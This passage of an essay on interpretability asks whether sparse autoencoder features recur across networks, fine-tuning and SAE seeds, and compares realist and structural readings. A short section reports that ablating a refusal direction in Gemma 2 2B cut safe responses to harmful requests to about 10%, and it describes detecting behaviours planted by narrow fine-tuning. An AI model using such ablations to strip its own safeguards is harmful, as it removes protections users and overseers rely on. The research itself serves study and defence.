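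### Networks of the same kind

Most research on features concerns language models, and two language models agree much more closely than a language model and a vision model do. In Koepke and colleagues' larger collections, pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept neighbour overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. The researchers also gave six language models captions of images from 1,000 categories and ranked the distances between captions within each category. The rankings were nearly the same in every model, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

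Copies of one model that differ only in their random seed may share even their metric geometry. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on one copy fails badly when applied to another. After a single rotation, estimated from one batch of activations, the SAE's explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 at the internal points tested in Pythia. Because a rotation changes directions but preserves distances and angles, this result makes the bolder structural claim plausible for such copies. However, explained variance depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary most, so smaller differences could go unnoticed.

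These results don't favour the structural reading over realism about individual features, because two networks that had learned the same features would also share the relations among them. The results would favour the structural reading only if the relations recurred where the features did not, so we also need to compare the features.

### Sparse autoencoder features in different networks

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M with a model of similar size built on Mamba, a design that works quite differently. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of both models. They then ran a million tokens through the models and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity had the highest correlation with it. To find out how much of the mismatch came from the change of design, they repeated the search with smaller changes:

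| What Pythia's SAE features were compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAEs with another seed, on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained with another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing only the SAE's seed produces most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. Using a newly trained network lowers the average correlation by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 0.02. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity when they compared individual neurons instead of SAE features, so the matches do not come merely from searching many candidates.

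A realist would expect this result if both networks had learned the same variables. The result also fits the perspectival prediction that similar networks look alike from the same standpoint. The structural reading is compatible with it but gives no reason to expect so many individual features to recur.

However, the best matches were mostly simple features, such as those active on a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. Both models divide text into the same tokens, and Heap and colleagues found that SAEs produce token-specific features even for networks with random weights. Wang and colleagues' main comparisons did not include an untrained network, which would have shown how many of these matches depend on learning. Pairs of more complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because both features responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples.

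Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested relations among features directly in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired features from two models by their activity, then used two measures to test whether the paired features had similarly arranged directions. SVCCA finds the linear transformations that bring the two sets of directions into closest agreement, so a good deal of stretching may not affect its result. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between features in one model with the corresponding distances in the other.

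For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the features were paired at random. RSA, which depends on distances, gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both results are far above chance. The RSA score is much lower than the SVCCA score, a difference in the same direction as in You and colleagues' results, but the two scales aren't directly comparable.

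Groups of features about the same subject also tended to correspond. Between two Pythia models, SVCCA similarity was 0.83 for 24 features about emotions, compared with 0.15 for random pairings of the same features. Between two Gemma models, features about countries scored 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that could have been due to chance.

These scores cover only a minority of the features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. That typically left about 20% of the pairs, though for two Llama models it left 7%, with an SVCCA score of 0.3. The evidence for recurring relations is therefore limited to features that themselves recur. Finding recurring relations among features without a partner would favour the structural reading over realism.

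A more recent approach is to train a single SAE for several networks. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses adapters to translate the activations of different language models into a common space, then trains one dictionary of 32,768 features there. Given the same input, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. The overlap was as high for OLMo, which the SAE had not been trained on. Some of this agreement may come from the adapters, since they are meant to make the models comparable.

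### Shared data, shared statistics or shared reality

Networks could have similar representations because they have learned about the same world or because they were trained on the same text, as Pythia and Mamba were. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what representations converge on.

Huh and colleagues' own mathematical argument gives one answer. They consider networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. In the ideal case, the dot product of the activations for observations $a$ and $b$ is, apart from a constant,

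$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur close together. If every event in the world produced exactly one image and one caption, images and captions would have the same probabilities, so both kinds of network would learn the same similarities. As an illustration, they recovered much the same arrangement of colours from text and from images, and it resembled human perception. But on this account, what the networks share is a table of co-occurrences.

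Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that such agreement does not show what the networks represent. They use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when a person sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. We can't tell from correlations alone whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents dogs and badly lit horses and is always right. Even if the state occurred in two networks for exactly the same inputs, we still couldn't tell. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To establish more, researchers would have to show what those structures do inside the network.

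A structural realist can reply that there may be nothing further to recover. Lopez-Paz (2026) collects the sources for this view in *Against All Likelihood*. Henri Poincaré held that the true relations between things "are the only reality we can attain". Robert Nozick defined an objective fact as one that stays the same under all admissible transformations, as the interval between two events does for all observers in special relativity. On this view, a relation has a good claim to be objective if it holds across networks with different seeds and designs, and across networks trained on images and on text. If the world produces the co-occurrences, a network that captures their structure also captures some of the world's structure.

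The weak point in this reply is the word "admissible", because, as Lopez-Paz acknowledges, no rule determines in advance which changes a fact should survive. The cross-network studies vary the network much more than they vary the source of the data. In an example from the same essay, a collection of text repeatedly states that the capital of France is Berlin. Every network trained on it might link Berlin to France, but their agreement would not be evidence about France. Networks trained on separately gathered data would provide a better test.

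The objection weakens the Platonic Representation Hypothesis more than the structural reading of features, which is a claim about the network, not the world outside it. If a network uses a relation between Berlin and France, the relation is real in that network even though it came from a false sentence. The structuralist still has to show that the network uses the relation, which agreement between networks can't establish.

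### Why agreement between networks does not divide one network

Even perfect agreement between two networks would not determine which features either of them has. Suppose that whenever network $X$ has the activation $\mathbf{x}$, network $Y$ has $R\mathbf{x}$, where $R$ is a rotation. Every distance, angle and neighbour is then the same in both. For an SAE trained on $X$, rotating both sides of the decoder's equation gives

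$$R\hat{\mathbf{x}} = R\,\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,(R\,\mathbf{d}_i)$$

Any dictionary for $X$, once rotated, works for $Y$ with the same strengths, reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. So if the two dictionaries for one plane, with directions 60 degrees apart, are equally good for $X$, their rotated versions are equally good for $Y$. Comparing $X$ with the second network therefore doesn't help us choose between them.

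Measures of similarity between networks deliberately ignore rotation because it doesn't affect how inputs relate to one another. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that dictionary-extraction methods also assume sparsity. Researchers who train SAEs on both networks make this assumption each time, so matching features could still be partly due to the SAE's loss.

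Suppose two language models both arrange the days of the week in a ring. Deciding whether seven separate features or the ring itself is real requires evidence from the rest of the network. Researchers could move an activation round the ring in small steps and record how the later layers respond. If the response in both models jumped at seven corresponding directions, that would favour realism about seven separate features. If it changed evenly all the way round, no direction would stand out, and the ring would be the better candidate for what is real.

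## Comparing a network before and after fine-tuning

Developers turn a base model, which continues a text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it on conversations. Because the chat model starts from the base model's weights, researchers can usually compare directions in the two networks entry by entry, unlike directions in independently trained networks.

Fine-tuning changes the network, so a feature may disappear because the mechanism it described has changed. Suppose researchers use a feature to explain how a model chooses plural verbs, and can't find it after fine-tuning the model on medical questions. If the model now gets plural verbs wrong, a realist would expect the feature to be gone. Its loss is evidence against the realist reading only if the model handles plurals as well as before. Even then, the network may have switched to a spare mechanism, like the separate sets of neurons that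 Yavuz found doing the same job.

A new SAE trained on the fine-tuned network would also differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning, because SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different dictionaries. Researchers avoid this by training one dictionary on both networks or by applying the old dictionary, unchanged, to the fine-tuned network.

### One dictionary for two networks

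A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two networks at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. For an input $x$, let $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}$ be the activations of the two models at the same layer. The encoder reads both and gives feature $j$ a single strength:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big)$$

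Each model has its own decoder:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

A feature therefore has one strength but two decoder vectors, which can differ in direction and length. Training minimises the reconstruction errors for both models plus a sparsity penalty, which in the original version is

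$$\mu\sum_j f_j\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

If only the chat model needs a feature, the penalty should shrink the feature's base vector to nothing. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right)$$

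The score is 0.5 when the two vectors have equal length and 1 when the base vector has length zero. Features scoring at least 0.9 count as "chat-only", which suggests that fine-tuning created them.

### How a sparsity penalty made shared features look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) checked whether chat-only features were really new. They trained a crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and it classified 3,176 features as chat-only. Most of these were also present in the base model.

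One is what they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model's activations and 0.1 in the base model's, and the feature is active at strength 1. In a simplified loss with squared errors, a base vector of length $\ell$ costs

$$(0.1-\ell)^2 + \mu\,\ell$$

The best length for the base vector is $0.1 - \mu/2$, or zero if $\mu$ is 0.2 or more. At $\mu = 0.2$, the chat vector still has a length of 0.9, so the feature looks chat-only even though the base model weakly represents the same concept.

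The other is latent decoupling, in which the base model's share of a concept ends up in other features. A feature that is active at strength 2 and has a vector of length 1 in each model has a penalty of $2(1+1) = 4$, leaving out $\mu$. The crosscoder could instead learn a chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with a vector of length 1 in one model and zero in the other. Their combined penalty is also $2(1+0) + 2(0+1) = 4$, and the reconstruction is identical, so the loss does not favor one shared feature over two separate ones.

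To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each chat-only feature and found the multiple of it that best fitted the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x \big\|\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x) - \beta\, f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\big\|^2$$

They did the same for the chat model and divided the first number by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Suppose a concept is always either absent or present at strength 2. If it is present in the base model on 90 of the 100 inputs that activate the feature, and in the chat model on 95, the two numbers are 1.8 and 1.9, and the ratio is about 0.95.

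They also calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the missed part, and decoupling puts it in the reconstructed part. A feature passed the test if its ratio was below 0.5 for the reconstructed part and below 0.2 for the missed part. Most of the chat-only features failed. In 109 pairs, a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

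Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which caps the number of active features instead of penalising the lengths of their vectors. This removes the pressure that shrinks weak vectors to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because two separate features take two places under the cap while a shared feature takes only one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test. Some were active when the user said something false or asked about the model's own feelings, and others were active on different kinds of requests that the model refuses.

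They also tested how the features affect behaviour. They added a group of features to the base model's activations, ran the remaining layers of the chat model on the result, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. For the opening words of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta_j$ closed 50% of the gap between the models, and the other half closed 6%. In the first crosscoder, the new test identified the more influential features, but $\Delta_j$ did not.

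### What depends on the method and what doesn't

Which features count as new depends on the sparsity rule, in a way we can work out from the rules themselves. This fits the perspectival reading. When Minder and colleagues used all the features, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap in behaviour for the opening words, so they captured the gap equally well but divided it into different features.

BatchTopK has its own bias, toward shared features. It selects a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over a chat-only feature that lowers it by 1.0 in only the chat model, because the shared feature's total reduction, 1.2, is larger. When Minder and colleagues applied the cap to each model separately to remove this bias, they got more chat-only features, but also more decoupling.

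The test measures how strongly the base model's activations contain a given direction on given inputs, which neither sparsity rule determines. A zero-length base vector suggested that the activations didn't contain the direction at all, but this was wrong for most of the 3,176 features. So it isn't enough to say, as a perspectivist might, that the features were new relative to one crosscoder and old relative to the other. The correction came from the network, as both realism and Massimi's version of perspectivism would lead one to expect. It supports only a modest realism, though, because the directions and inputs tested still came from the crosscoder, and finding a direction in the base model's activations doesn't show that the base model uses it as a feature.

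Minder and colleagues also could not tell whether a chat-specific feature was a new direction or an old one that had become active in new contexts. About 60% of the 109 pairs were active mostly on different inputs, and some were almost never active together. In those cases the direction survived fine-tuning, but the rule for when it is active changed. A feature consists of both a direction and a rule, so anyone who claims that a feature survived has to say which of the two they mean.

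### New features or old ones reused

In 2024, researchers reported that an SAE trained on a base model usually worked on the chat version too, and took this as a sign that the two models had very similar activations. The base model's SAE did not work on the chat version of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights differed unusually far from the base model's.

In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue that similarity isn't the whole explanation. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features, 100 of them active at a time, on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The SAEs left more variance unexplained when applied to chat models in conversation, but most of the increase came from the change of text. Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained share by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model added another 2% to 3%.

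Galichin and colleagues then looked at words for which the two models' activations had a cosine below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. The old SAEs still reconstructed the chat model's activations fairly well, but with a different set of features. The overlap between the two sets of active features was between 0.1 and 0.5, so roughly 18 to 67 of the 100 were the same. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active. But they had selected these words because the activations differed, and two equally different activations from a single model might share just as few active features.

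Their main example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They calculated a refusal direction by subtracting the chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then approximated this direction with the 64 old features whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests. The approximation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, yet removing it from the activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. When they chose the 64 features by their activity in the base model instead, the share fell only to about 70%. The two groups shared five features.

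Minder and colleagues studied the same pair of models and found refusal features specific to the chat model. Their result differs from Galichin and colleagues' partly because of the methods. A crosscoder can give the chat model a vector of its own, while an old SAE can only describe changes in terms of old features. If fine-tuning had created a new refusal direction, the old encoder would still have responded with whichever of its features pointed in the most similar direction. Galichin and colleagues' result is therefore about equally likely whether the direction is new or the network assembled it from old parts.

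One way to make progress is to ask whether the base model could already respond to the direction. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, provide some evidence. They studied ten models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact about baking, hinting at a secret word or giving risky financial advice. Such training changes activations very little, so an ordinary crosscoder spends its limited number of active features on what the two models share. To counter this, they reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a term to the loss:

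$$\Big\|(\mathbf{h}^{\text{tuned}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{j \in D} f_j\,\big(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{tuned}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

For all ten models, the Delta-Crosscoder found at least one feature whose vector strengthened or weakened the trained behaviour when the researchers added or subtracted it. Other crosscoders found such a feature for only four to six of the models. Minder and colleagues had shown that a crosscoder can report too many new features, and this comparison suggests that correcting for that can leave it reporting too few.

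Adding the same vectors to the base model often produced the trained behaviour. For example, the base model began to agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Its later layers could therefore already respond to the direction, even though ordinary prompts did not produce the behaviour. This supports the view that fine-tuning reuses what the network already has. The evidence was weaker for a model that had acquired a preference for cats, because the vector made the base model produce text about animals in general.

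To check that the method doesn't find differences where none exist, Kassem and colleagues applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For every reserved feature, the two vectors had almost the same length, and none of these features had a consistent effect on behaviour. This test is easy to pass because identical copies have identical activations on the same text, so the term above has no difference to fit. A harder test would compare the model with a copy fine-tuned on ordinary text, whose activations differ but whose behaviour hardly does.

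### Does the geometry survive?

If features change, a structuralist hopes that the relations among activations stay the same. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, seems at first to show this. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared each result with the original, using both the raw activations and the strengths that an unchanged SAE with about 262,000 features gave for them. The table shows the average cosines at the end of training:

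| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Feature strengths, layer 7 | Feature strengths, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Responding to harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

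Chopra concludes that fine-tuning leaves the raw geometry largely undisturbed but substantially alters the features. The raw cosines can't establish the first claim, because they include whatever all activations have in common. Suppose fine-tuning moves an activation from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The cosine between the two is 0.98. But if every activation has a first entry of about 10, the SAE's offset removes it and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so everything that distinguished this input from others has been reversed. Testing whether the relations between inputs survived would require comparing inputs with one another in each model.

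Chopra measured the changes on held-out examples of the task the model was learning, where one would most expect behaviour to change. Features that changed without an obvious connection to the task are more relevant. At layer 22, after training on sentence implication, four of the ten most affected features concerned computer code. If the model's coding had stayed the same, that would be evidence against those features or their descriptions, but Chopra didn't test coding.

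Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) compared inputs with one another in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. They fine-tuned the image network of CLIP, a pair of networks that matches images with captions, to classify ImageNet photographs, with and without measures to limit the changes. They then used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar each fine-tuned network was to the original. They also applied the original network's sparse autoencoder (SAE), unchanged, to each fine-tuned network and measured feature overlap, the share of the originally active features that were still active.

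| Network | CKA with original | Variance unexplained by SAE | Feature overlap | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Weights averaged with the original's | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Penalty on changes to activations | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8% | 64.5% |

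After ordinary fine-tuning, the old SAE did worse than guessing the average activation every time, which would leave a share of 1.00 unexplained. Morelli and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "fundamentally alters the basis of the representation space". Fine-tuning also changed the distances among the images. CKA ignores rotation, so it would have stayed at 1.00 if fine-tuning had only rotated the activations.

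This result is evidence against the idea that metric geometry always survives fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against the bolder structural reading, because that reading predicts survival only for the relations behind unchanged behaviour, and some behaviour did change, with accuracy rising by 13 percentage points. The result does not test the cautious structural reading, because Morelli and colleagues did not report whether each image kept the same nearest neighbours.

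The last row is more favourable to structuralists. A penalty on the squared distance between the old and new activations kept CKA at 1.00, yet a third of the original features were no longer active. The preserved geometry is expected, since the penalty was meant to preserve it. The change in features is more informative, although this SAE always keeps a fixed number of features active, so a small shift can replace a feature that was barely strong enough to be included. Behaviour had changed here too. The test would be fairer if it counted the overlap only for images that both networks classify the same way and gave more weight to strongly active features.

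The second and last rows also show that two networks can have similar ImageNet accuracy but very different geometry. These two differ by more than five points on the ImageNet variants, which include sketches and other unusual pictures. Testing only on the training task is therefore not enough to show that behaviour stayed the same.

### Retraining an old dictionary

If an old dictionary fails on a fine-tuned network, researchers can train it a little more on the new activations. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested what this restores. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each on about 5 million tokens of text generated by the previous one. They also trained a second copy of each model on the same amount of real text, to separate the effect of the generated text from the effect of further training.

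After five generations, the models predicted real text worse than their comparison copies did, with perplexity 2.13 times as high for Pythia and 1.46 times as high for Gemma. The original SAEs also reconstructed the models' activations less accurately than those of the comparison copies, and this gap grew over the generations. On Pythia, it appeared with three dictionary sizes and three SAE designs. On Gemma, it was slight at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. Further training of the SAEs removed most of the gap for both models.

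Gupte and colleagues then tested classifiers that used one, two, five or all of the dictionary's features on 35 tasks, such as identifying a text's language or topic. For Pythia, classifiers using the whole dictionary did about as well as on the comparison copy. Those using a few features did worse, especially those using only one, and retraining the SAE didn't fix this. The dictionary as a whole still contained the information, but it was less concentrated in individual features.

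A rotation shows how this can happen without affecting reconstruction. Suppose that $z_1$ carries the information a task needs and $z_2$ is unrelated to it. Turning the two directions by 45 degrees in their plane gives

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

Each new strength mixes the useful information with something irrelevant. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ vary equally, the absolute correlation of each new strength with $z_1$ is 0.71. A classifier that uses both new strengths can still recover $z_1$ exactly, as $(z_1' - z_2')/\sqrt2$. Gupte and colleagues prove this for autoencoders without a sparsity rule. Since such a rule can favour one version over the other, the proof doesn't show that the SAEs on Pythia underwent a rotation.

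The structural reading would predict the Pythia result if the subspace had survived but the features within it had not. A realist can reply that the network's predictions were much worse, so the network itself had changed and may really have spread the information out. The retraining could also explain the result, because Gupte and colleagues did not train new SAEs from scratch. And a classifier with access to thousands of features can recover almost anything the activations contain, so its success is weak evidence of which relations survived.

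Gemma's results differed from Pythia's. The decline in classifiers with few features was clearest at layer 12, and retraining the SAE reversed much of it. At layer 19, where the old SAE's reconstructions were worst, the results fluctuated with no clear trend. Removing features to see what classifiers lost gave mixed results for both models. Gemma may also have changed less during training because its lower-precision arithmetic can round small updates to zero. Each model had only one training run per type of text, so it isn't clear whether the difference between Pythia and Gemma would recur.

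### The missing experiment

None of these studies followed individual features, subspaces, relations and behaviour all through a single fine-tuning run. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) comes closest to tracking individual features. It trains a new SAE on each of a series of checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different stages of training, and matches features between successive checkpoints by how closely their activity correlates. But it covers the original training, when most behaviour is still developing. And because each checkpoint has a new SAE, some features may seem to disappear only because the next SAE didn't learn them.

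In a suitable experiment, researchers would start before fine-tuning by choosing several behaviours that the new data should not affect, such as using plural verbs, and using ablation to find the features each one depends on. They would save checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and train several SAEs on each one, with different seeds. They would also train a second copy of the network further on ordinary text, to see how much changes without any new skill.

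With several seeds, researchers can separate the effects of fine-tuning from the SAEs' own instability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75% of features match between two SAEs trained on the original network, and 60% match between an SAE trained on the original and one trained on the fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning then accounts for only 15 of the 40 percentage points of missing matches. The researchers would need a similar baseline for subspaces, whose overlap can be high by chance, and for relations, which they would have to specify in advance. The relations could be each input's nearest neighbours for the cautious structural reading and the distances among inputs for the bolder one.

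At each checkpoint, researchers would check that the chosen behaviours had not changed, on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones, and repeat the ablations. If the features behind an unchanged behaviour kept their directions and effects, that would favour realism about individual features and the perspectival reading over the structural one. If those features were replaced while their neighbours and the subspace stayed the same, and removing the subspace still disrupted the behaviour, that would favour the structural reading. If the relations disappeared as well, both realists and structuralists would have to show that the network had switched to a different mechanism. The checkpoints would help them do so, because during a switch, ablating the old mechanism should come to matter less and ablating the new one should come to matter more.

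## Carrying an intervention from one decomposition to another

Suppose that removing one SAE's feature from a language model's activations stops the model from naming the day after Monday. A second SAE describes the same activations, so removing some part of its description should have the same effect. A realist about individual features expects that part to be a matching feature. A structuralist expects an equivalent change to exist even if no feature matches. We can't use similarity scores to decide between these views, because two features can be similar in one respect and still have different effects.

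### Similar features with different effects

Let feature $j$ of one dictionary have strength $f_j$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_j$, and let feature $k$ of the other have strength $g_k$ and direction $\mathbf{e}_k$. Ablating feature $j$ subtracts $f_j\mathbf{d}_j$ from the activation. If this change is small, and the later layers respond to small changes in the same way on every input, a single matrix $J$ can stand for those layers. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the similarity between the effects of the two ablations is then

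$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j g_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[g_k^2]}}\;\cos(J\mathbf{d}_j,\, J\mathbf{e}_k)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The first factor is 1 if the two strengths always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if the features are never active together. The second is the cosine of the two directions after the later layers have transformed them.

Two features with the same direction can therefore have unrelated effects, for example if one is active only on names and the other only on numbers. Features with perpendicular directions can also have the same effect. If the later layers use only the sum of an activation's two entries, removing one unit along (1, 0) changes the output as much as removing one unit along (0, 1).

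Two dictionaries could share a subspace, or even every feature direction in it, and single-feature ablations could still have different effects in each. A structuralist who expects these ablations to carry over must therefore treat when features are active as one of the relations that recur across dictionaries.

### Ablating a feature and its partner

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) compared effects directly in two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Each network cuts an image into patches and computes an activation for every patch at each of its 12 layers. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds on one layer, sampled 128 features from each, and used the Hungarian algorithm to find each sampled feature's partner in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs.

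For each pair, Li ablated the feature, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output, $\boldsymbol\delta$. Li then went back to the original activations, ablated the partner instead and recorded the change $\boldsymbol\delta'$. The output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\boldsymbol\delta' - \boldsymbol\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\boldsymbol\delta\|^2}$$

with both sums running over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen. A pair passes this output test if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. If ablating the partner changes the output in the same direction but only half as much, $\epsilon$ is $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and the pair just passes. If the two changes are equally large but 30 degrees apart, $\epsilon$ is $2 - 2\cos 30^\circ \approx 0.27$ and the pair fails.

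| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in each dictionary | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Features active at a time | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Features that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

The exact bound makes only a moderate difference. For SigLIP, 34% of pairs would pass at a bound of 0.1 and 46% at 0.5, so most pairs either agree closely or hardly agree at all.

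Such agreement almost never happens by chance. When Li paired features with those of SAEs whose directions stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. With SAEs trained on random data that had the same covariances as the real activations, only one of 5,120 pairs passed. When Li shuffled the partners among the sampled features, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Li also copied each SAE, keeping every direction but swapping the rules for when the features are active. Each feature then had a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but still no pair passed.

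Features that pass in one SAE also tend to pass in others. If every pair at DINOv2's layer 6 had an independent 12% chance of passing, we would expect about 0.1 of the 640 features to pass in all four other SAEs, but 50 did. These features recur in direction, activity and effect, as a realist expects of a network's own features. On most of the SAEs, they also reconstructed more of the activations than the same number of features drawn at random from the sample.

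The failures are harder for a realist to explain. At layer 6, 88% of pairs failed, including 208 of the 512 whose encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7. The perspectival reading has the same difficulty, because the SAEs differed only in their seeds.

Li also tried to check whether a feature that passes keeps its meaning, by comparing features with the outlines of labelled objects in the images. More than nine in ten features didn't correspond to any labelled object, so this question remains open.

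### Predicting which effects carry over

Running the later layers for every ablation is slow, so Li looked for faster ways to predict which pairs pass. One rule uses only the SAEs' weights and predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. It was wrong for 57, 66 and 86 of the 2,560 pairs in the three settings.

The other rule compares what the two features contribute to the activations at the layer where the ablation takes place. Let $c$ be the cosine of their directions, $\rho$ the first factor in the formula of Suvorikova and colleagues, and $r$ the partner's overall strength divided by the feature's. The error at that layer is

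$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

and the rule predicts a pass if this is at most 0.25. It was wrong for only 34, 23 and 34 pairs. Li added this rule after seeing the first results, but it also made fewer mistakes than the cosine rule on new images and on a new sample of features.

By this formula, two features can meet the usual threshold for a match, a cosine of 0.7, and still have a large error. If they are always equally active, the error is 0.6, and giving the partner the best possible strength, $r = 0.7$, only lowers it to 0.51. Two features with identical directions also fail if $\rho$ is 0.8 and $r$ is 1, since the error is then 0.4. Studies that count matches at 0.7 therefore probably overstate how many features have the same effect in another dictionary.

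The output test adds information even though the layer rule works very well. In the two settings where only one layer follows the ablation, the rank correlation between the error at the layer and the error at the output was 0.98. At DINOv2's layer 6, where six layers follow, it was 0.86. In one pair at layer 11, the features agreed closely at the layer, with an error of 0.18, but had an output error of 0.45. This disagreement persisted on new images.

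### When no single feature matches

There were 2,048, 1,222 and 544 pairs with an encoder or decoder cosine of 0.7 or less in the three settings, and none of them passed. The formula already makes failure likely for pairs with a low decoder cosine. But a structuralist might expect several features of the second SAE to do together what no single one can.

Li tested this in two ways. One method added up to eight features of the second SAE, one at a time, as long as each brought the sum of their contributions closer to the first feature's contribution. The other, ridge regression, gave a weight $w_k$ to every feature in the second dictionary, so that

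$$f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \approx \sum_k w_k\, g_k(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{e}_k$$

Li fitted the weights on one set of 500 images and measured the output error on another. Among the pairs with a low cosine, ridge regression produced 17 passes out of 3,814 (2, 4 and 11). Adding features one at a time produced 5 passes, and in 86% to 95% of cases this method found no feature worth adding.

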